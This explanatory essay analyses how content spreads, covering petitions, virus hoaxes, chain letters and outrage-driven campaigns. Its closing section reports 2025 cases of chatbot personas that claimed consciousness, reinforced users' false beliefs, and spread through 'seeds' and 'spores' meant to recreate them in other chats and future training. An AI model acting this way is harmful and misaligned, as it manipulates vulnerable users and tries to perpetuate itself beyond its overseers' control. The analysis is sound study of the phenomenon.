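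One obvious obstacle is the number of showings required. Estimating a click rate of 3% to within about 10% takes around 3,200 showings. Suppose each signer of a petition brings in a Poisson-distributed number of new signers, with a mean of R = 0.5. Estimating R to the same precision takes about 200 signers. If one viewer in a thousand signs, each wording needs 200,000 showings, about 60 times as many as the click rate. Real sharing is more uneven than a Poisson distribution, so the real number would be higher. The organisers would also have to wait for signers to share the petition and for their friends to respond, while a click comes within seconds.

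Simulation avoids the cost and delay of testing posts on real people. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), Coppolillo and colleagues rewarded a language model based on how a simulated social network responded to its posts. Such a reward can count people who get a post from other people, so it is closer to R than a count of clicks or likes is. But the researchers choose the rule for how simulated users respond. If that rule makes simulated users share whatever agrees with their opinions, the model will learn to write posts that agree with them, whether or not real people share for that reason.

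## Case reports of chain letters, campaigns and chatbot personas

Some texts have spread widely from person to person without anyone optimizing them for a score. Chain letters spread by email for years, and in 2025 chatbot users shared texts that made other people's chatbots adopt a similar persona. Reports of such cases can trace real content through steps that experiments usually study separately, but people tend to write the reports only after the content has spread.

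### Hoaxes that ask readers to forward them

A virus hoax is an email that warns of a nonexistent computer virus and urges readers to forward the warning to everyone they know. In *Operationalization of Meme Selection Criteria*, Chielens and Heylighen used hoaxes to test Heylighen's list of helpful traits, because people normally forward a hoax without changing its text.

In an online survey, 195 people rated six hoaxes from 1 to 5 on originality, simplicity, danger, benefit, the authority of the source and the pressure to pass the message on. The researchers estimated each hoax's success by searching for distinctive phrases from its text and counting the copies on web pages and in newsgroups.

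Only originality and benefit correlated strongly with the number of copies. People may take longer to recognise a new type of hoax as fake. A hoax scored higher on benefit if it offered a remedy, such as deleting a certain file. The file was an ordinary part of the reader's system, so readers who looked for it would find it, and this seemed to confirm the warning.

With six hoaxes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Having 195 raters makes the ratings more precise, but the sample is still six hoaxes. The first hoax of its kind may also have had more time to accumulate copies than its imitators, which would produce a correlation with originality even if originality didn't help it spread.

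Pressure to forward the message showed no clear correlation with how widely the hoaxes spread, although it is their most obvious feature. Chielens and Heylighen suggest that hoaxes get into databases only if they have succeeded, so those in the study may all have been close to the best level of pressure. Too much pressure could reduce spread, because readers would laugh at an email that consisted only of pleas to forward it. If hoaxes rated 2, 3 and 4 for pressure produced 50, 100 and 50 copies, the correlation would be zero, even though the right amount of pressure doubled the number of copies. Sending out versions of one hoax with different amounts of pressure would test the effect better than comparing famous hoaxes.

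The number of copies online is also a poor measure of any one factor. It reflects how many people first sent the hoax, how old it is and how well it spread, and it includes pages that quote the hoax to debunk it. The study didn't record how many people noticed the email, remembered it or forwarded it. Retention probably matters little when people forward a warning at once. The lack of data on conversion is the most serious gap, because someone who doubts a warning may still forward it just in case.

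### Petitions hundreds of steps deep

Chain-letter petitions leave a better record because each signer adds a name to the list and forwards the email, so a surviving copy shows the path it took. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, used such records to reconstruct the spread of two petitions. According to a Carleton College source with the same title, one claimed to support government funding for the US public broadcasters NPR and PBS, and the other to oppose the war in Iraq.

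The two petitions formed narrow trees that continued for several hundred steps, although one might expect a successful petition to reach a huge number of people in a few steps. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg reproduced these long, narrow trees with a model in which people's friends tend to know each other and some people respond much later than others.

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson offered a simpler explanation in 2010. According to Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010), they argued that an ordinary branching process can produce such trees if the petitions are rare survivors and most others failed much earlier. *A likelihood-based framework for the analysis of discussion threads* (2012) calls this the selection bias hypothesis.

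A calculation shows how it works. Suppose every petition starts with one signer and has R = 0.95, with the same uneven sharing as in the 1/Rⁿ rule. The chance that a petition lasts at least n rounds is

Rⁿ × (1 − R) / (1 − Rⁿ⁺¹)

The chance that a petition lasts 100 rounds is about one in 3,400. Those that do average only 20 new signers in the hundredth round, so their trees are narrow and deep even though R is below 1. At R = 1.2, the average number of new signers in the hundredth round would be about 83 million if the supply of people were unlimited. A long, narrow tree therefore suggests that R was close to 1, but R could have been slightly above or below it.

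The lists of names provide no evidence on exposure or retention, because people who deleted the email left no trace. Their absence also makes the lists overstate conversion and onward transmission. Everyone on a list signed, and everyone except the last signer must have passed the petition to at least one person who also signed. The list would look the same even if only one recipient in a hundred signed and forwarded it.

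### Counting the failures

Researchers can sometimes measure how much leaving out failures changes a result. In 2009, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest to find ten balloons placed around the country, and the winning team rewarded people for recruiting others. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (2010) reports that participants recruited an average of 0.93 people each, excluding those who joined directly and recruited nobody. Including them lowers the average to 0.80.

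The total-reach formula gives about 14 people per seed for an R of 0.93 and five for an R of 0.80. The two averages also imply that about 70% of the seeds recruited nobody. A researcher who studied only recruitment trees with at least two people would have overestimated total reach per seed almost threefold.

Case reports usually leave out many failures. *This is Viral*, a blog post about news stories, pictures and videos on Twitter, reports that researchers found hundreds of truly viral events among more than a billion items, or less than one in a million. Someone who collected only the viral items could describe their shared traits in detail without knowing whether the rest had them too.

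Missing data can make estimates of R too low or too high. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* explains that if health officials miss cases of a disease independently of one another, outbreaks look smaller and the estimate of R is too low. But if they find one case and then search for others connected to it, they may record larger outbreaks on average and overestimate R. An investigator who follows links from one enthusiast's page to the next also finds cases through their connections, and so may overestimate R for the same reason.

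One remedy is to leave out the part of the spread that attracted attention. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* covers an outbreak that began at Disneyland in California. Researchers studied it because it was large, so an estimate of R from the first infections in the park would almost certainly have been too high. They instead followed infections passed on by people who had caught measles there. Similarly, someone who notices a petition because it has grown could estimate R from the people who join afterwards.

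Without such a correction, a case report can show that a combination of factors occurs. The two petitions show that an email can pass through hundreds of people who each sign it and send it on. Researchers would need to count the petitions that failed to learn how often this happens, and compare petitions that differ in only one respect to learn why.

### Attention and agreement in *The Toxoplasma of Rage*

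*The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, proposes a reason why controversial stories crowd out others. His main example is PETA, an animal rights organisation that had offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat. News sites attacked the offer, as they had attacked many of PETA's earlier stunts. Alexander contrasts PETA with Vegan Outreach, a charity that campaigns on the same issue while offending hardly anyone and that, he says, nobody has heard of.

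He argues that most people who learn about factory farming already disapprove of it, so campaigners mainly lack attention. PETA gets attention by making people angry, which turns some of them against its cause. In terms of the four factors, PETA has high exposure and low conversion, while Vegan Outreach has the opposite.

This is plausible, but the comparison includes no figures for how many people either organisation persuaded. The two may differ in budget, age and number of staff, any of which could explain why one is better known. People can also know PETA's name without remembering its arguments.

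The essay reports that posts about charity on Alexander's blog averaged about 2,000 views, while posts he expected to start fights averaged about 16,000. Page views don't measure conversion, but the divisive posts would persuade fewer people in total only if their conversion rate were less than an eighth of the charity posts' rate.

Alexander also suggests that a divisive campaign can drive people to the other side, which the four-factor formula can't represent because c is never below zero. Suppose a mild campaign reaches 2,000 people and persuades 5%, or 100. A divisive one reaches 16,000, persuades 3% and turns 2.5% against the cause. It gains 480 supporters and loses 400, a net gain of 80. Counting only new supporters would make the divisive campaign look almost five times as effective as the mild one.

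Alexander cites two deaths in 2014 as evidence of such a backlash. In New York, Eric Garner, a Black man, died after a police officer choked him. A month later, an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, fatally shot Michael Brown, a Black 18-year-old. Of white Americans who expressed an opinion, 63% sided with Garner in the first case, while 73% sided with the officer in the second. The Ferguson case got far more attention. The share of white people confident that their local police treated races equally rose from 35% before the story to 52% after it.

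The rise is consistent with a backlash, but comparing two polls can't show what confidence would have been without the story. Alexander notes that confidence may also have risen because people's own police looked good compared with those in Ferguson. He chose the two cases after seeing how much attention each had received, and many things besides controversy, such as the protests in Ferguson, could explain the difference in attention.

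Choosing cases in this way can also make weak evidence look more common than it is. The essay discusses a discredited *Rolling Stone* report of a rape at the University of Virginia, and argues that such stories spread because people can dispute them. If 5% of stories rest on weak evidence, and these are ten times as likely as other stories to become national news, then about a third of national news stories would rest on weak evidence, even if no activist or editor preferred them because their evidence was weak.

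His most convincing point is about onward transmission. Tumblr, a blogging site, didn't let people comment on a post directly, so anyone who wanted to insult its author had to repost it in full to their own followers. Suppose each share of an argument leads to 0.6 more shares on the same side and 0.6 on the other. The argument would fade if only one side shared it, but when both do, each share leads to 1.2 more, so it grows. Its spread then depends on opponents, which is an extreme form of sharing by unconverted people.

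Campaigns can spread without being controversial. The ice bucket challenge, which raised money for research into the disease ALS, spread in the same year without dividing people into hostile groups. Tucker's results for outrageous advertisements better support the narrower claim that provocation can win attention while making an advertisement less persuasive. A direct test of the PETA example would show people one of the two campaigns at random and then measure their support for the cause.

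### Chatbot personas in 2025

Adele Lopez collected a different set of cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Around April 2025, ChatGPT users, mostly using GPT-4o, began to say that they had "awakened" their AI. The AI's persona, the character it plays in a conversation, would claim to be conscious and write at length about spirals, recursion and the unity of AI systems. The user then posted these writings on Reddit, often in partnership with the persona.

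Many of these pairs published short texts, which users called "seeds", designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. They also made "spores", longer records intended to restore one specific persona, sometimes in another company's model. Some hoped developers would train future models on their posts. Lopez found that effects on users varied widely. She considers most of the relationships harmful because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but she also describes benign cases and treats psychosis as an exception.

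In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez says she had recorded 115 specific cases on Reddit and guesses the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Even 20,000 would be about one in 10,000 of the 190 million people she assumes use ChatGPT daily.

The evidence on the four factors is uneven:

- Exposure is unmeasured, since nobody knows how many people noticed each seed. Moderators of ordinary subreddits soon removed many of the posts, and this led users to create forums of their own, where readers were probably interested already.
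- Retention seems to have been high, at least in the recorded cases, where the relationships lasted for weeks or months. Users didn't have to remember much, because they could save a persona in a file, and from 10 April ChatGPT could draw on past chats.
- The only evidence on conversion concerns models. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. She didn't measure how many people who read a seed tried it, or came to believe in the persona.
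- Onward transmission looks high because of how she found the cases. She searched public posts, so people who kept a persona to themselves could not appear among the 115.

The cases therefore show that someone can go through every step in sequence, finding a seed, keeping the resulting persona for months, taking its claims seriously and publishing new seeds. The cases don't show how many people stopped at each step.

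R is also unknown, although the total-reach formula could give an estimate. If 30 of 100 users had started with someone else's seed and the other 70 had met their persona without one, R would be 0.3. Lopez found only a few transcripts, and in those the user had often begun with a seed. But she thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, because users were upset to find others publishing what they had thought were their own discoveries. If she is right, R may have been quite low, and most of the similarity came from a shared cause.

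### Selection, training or demand

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* compares the personas to parasites. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, develops this into an explanation based on selection. A text that leads people to publish it will become more common whether or not its claims are true. The essay treats the pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as more like a symptom, so a friendly persona can belong to a harmful pattern.

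Selection takes time, however. If each round lasted two weeks, there were about nine rounds between early April and early August, enough for a variant with an R 20% higher than its rivals' to grow from 1% of cases to about 5%. So selection among seeds could have refined the personas over the summer, but it can't easily explain why so many appeared at the start of April. A commenter on Lopez's post points to older chatbot characters as likely ancestors, which would have given selection more time.

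A change in the model explains the timing better. Lopez suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, because the rise had begun before OpenAI released the flattering update it later withdrew. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argues that a model trained for engagement or approval would learn to produce vaguely spiritual text, because some people respond to it very strongly. Such text would appear in private chats even if nobody shared it.

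Other commenters emphasise what users wanted. One objects that calling the texts infectious ignores the users' reasons, like describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. People who think a conscious being needs help may publish its messages out of kindness. Lopez agrees that many users were trying to bring out this behaviour and wanted to show it off. She lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors. But she had no comparison group, and people who write about mysticism on Reddit are easier to identify than people who don't.

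The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| What to compare | If texts were selected because they spread | If the model was trained to please | If users already wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats of people who have never seen a seed | Few personas | Many, on models with such training | Many, but mainly among interested users |
| The same seed on differently trained models | Similar results | Large differences | Similar results if users keep trying |
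| Early and late versions of a seed | Later ones spread better | No particular trend | Changes follow users' interests |

Lopez's impression that GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce these personas unprompted supports the training explanation. The marked decline after OpenAI retired the model on 7 August also supports it, though OpenAI brought the model back within days. But the retirement would also have slowed selection, because the texts worked best on that model. Most ChatGPT users never reported such a persona, so training alone doesn't explain who was affected.

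The explanations can all be partly right. Training may have made the personas easy to produce, users with a prior interest may have taken them seriously, and the texts people reposted most may then have become the most common. A published reply, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), praises Lopez for giving later investigators a vocabulary but disputes two of her central claims.

*Persona Parasitology* offers a test of the selection account. By late 2026, there should be distinct types of persona suited to different routes of transmission, with some maintaining long private relationships and others prompting a burst of public posts. The public type should also do more harm, because it can spread even if the user functions only long enough to post. Finding that personas still look much the same everywhere would count against strong selection. The essay acknowledges that a small number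 of cases would slow any change, and that quiet, harmless relationships may be missing from the record. A fair test would therefore need to sample chatbot users at random, including those who never post.
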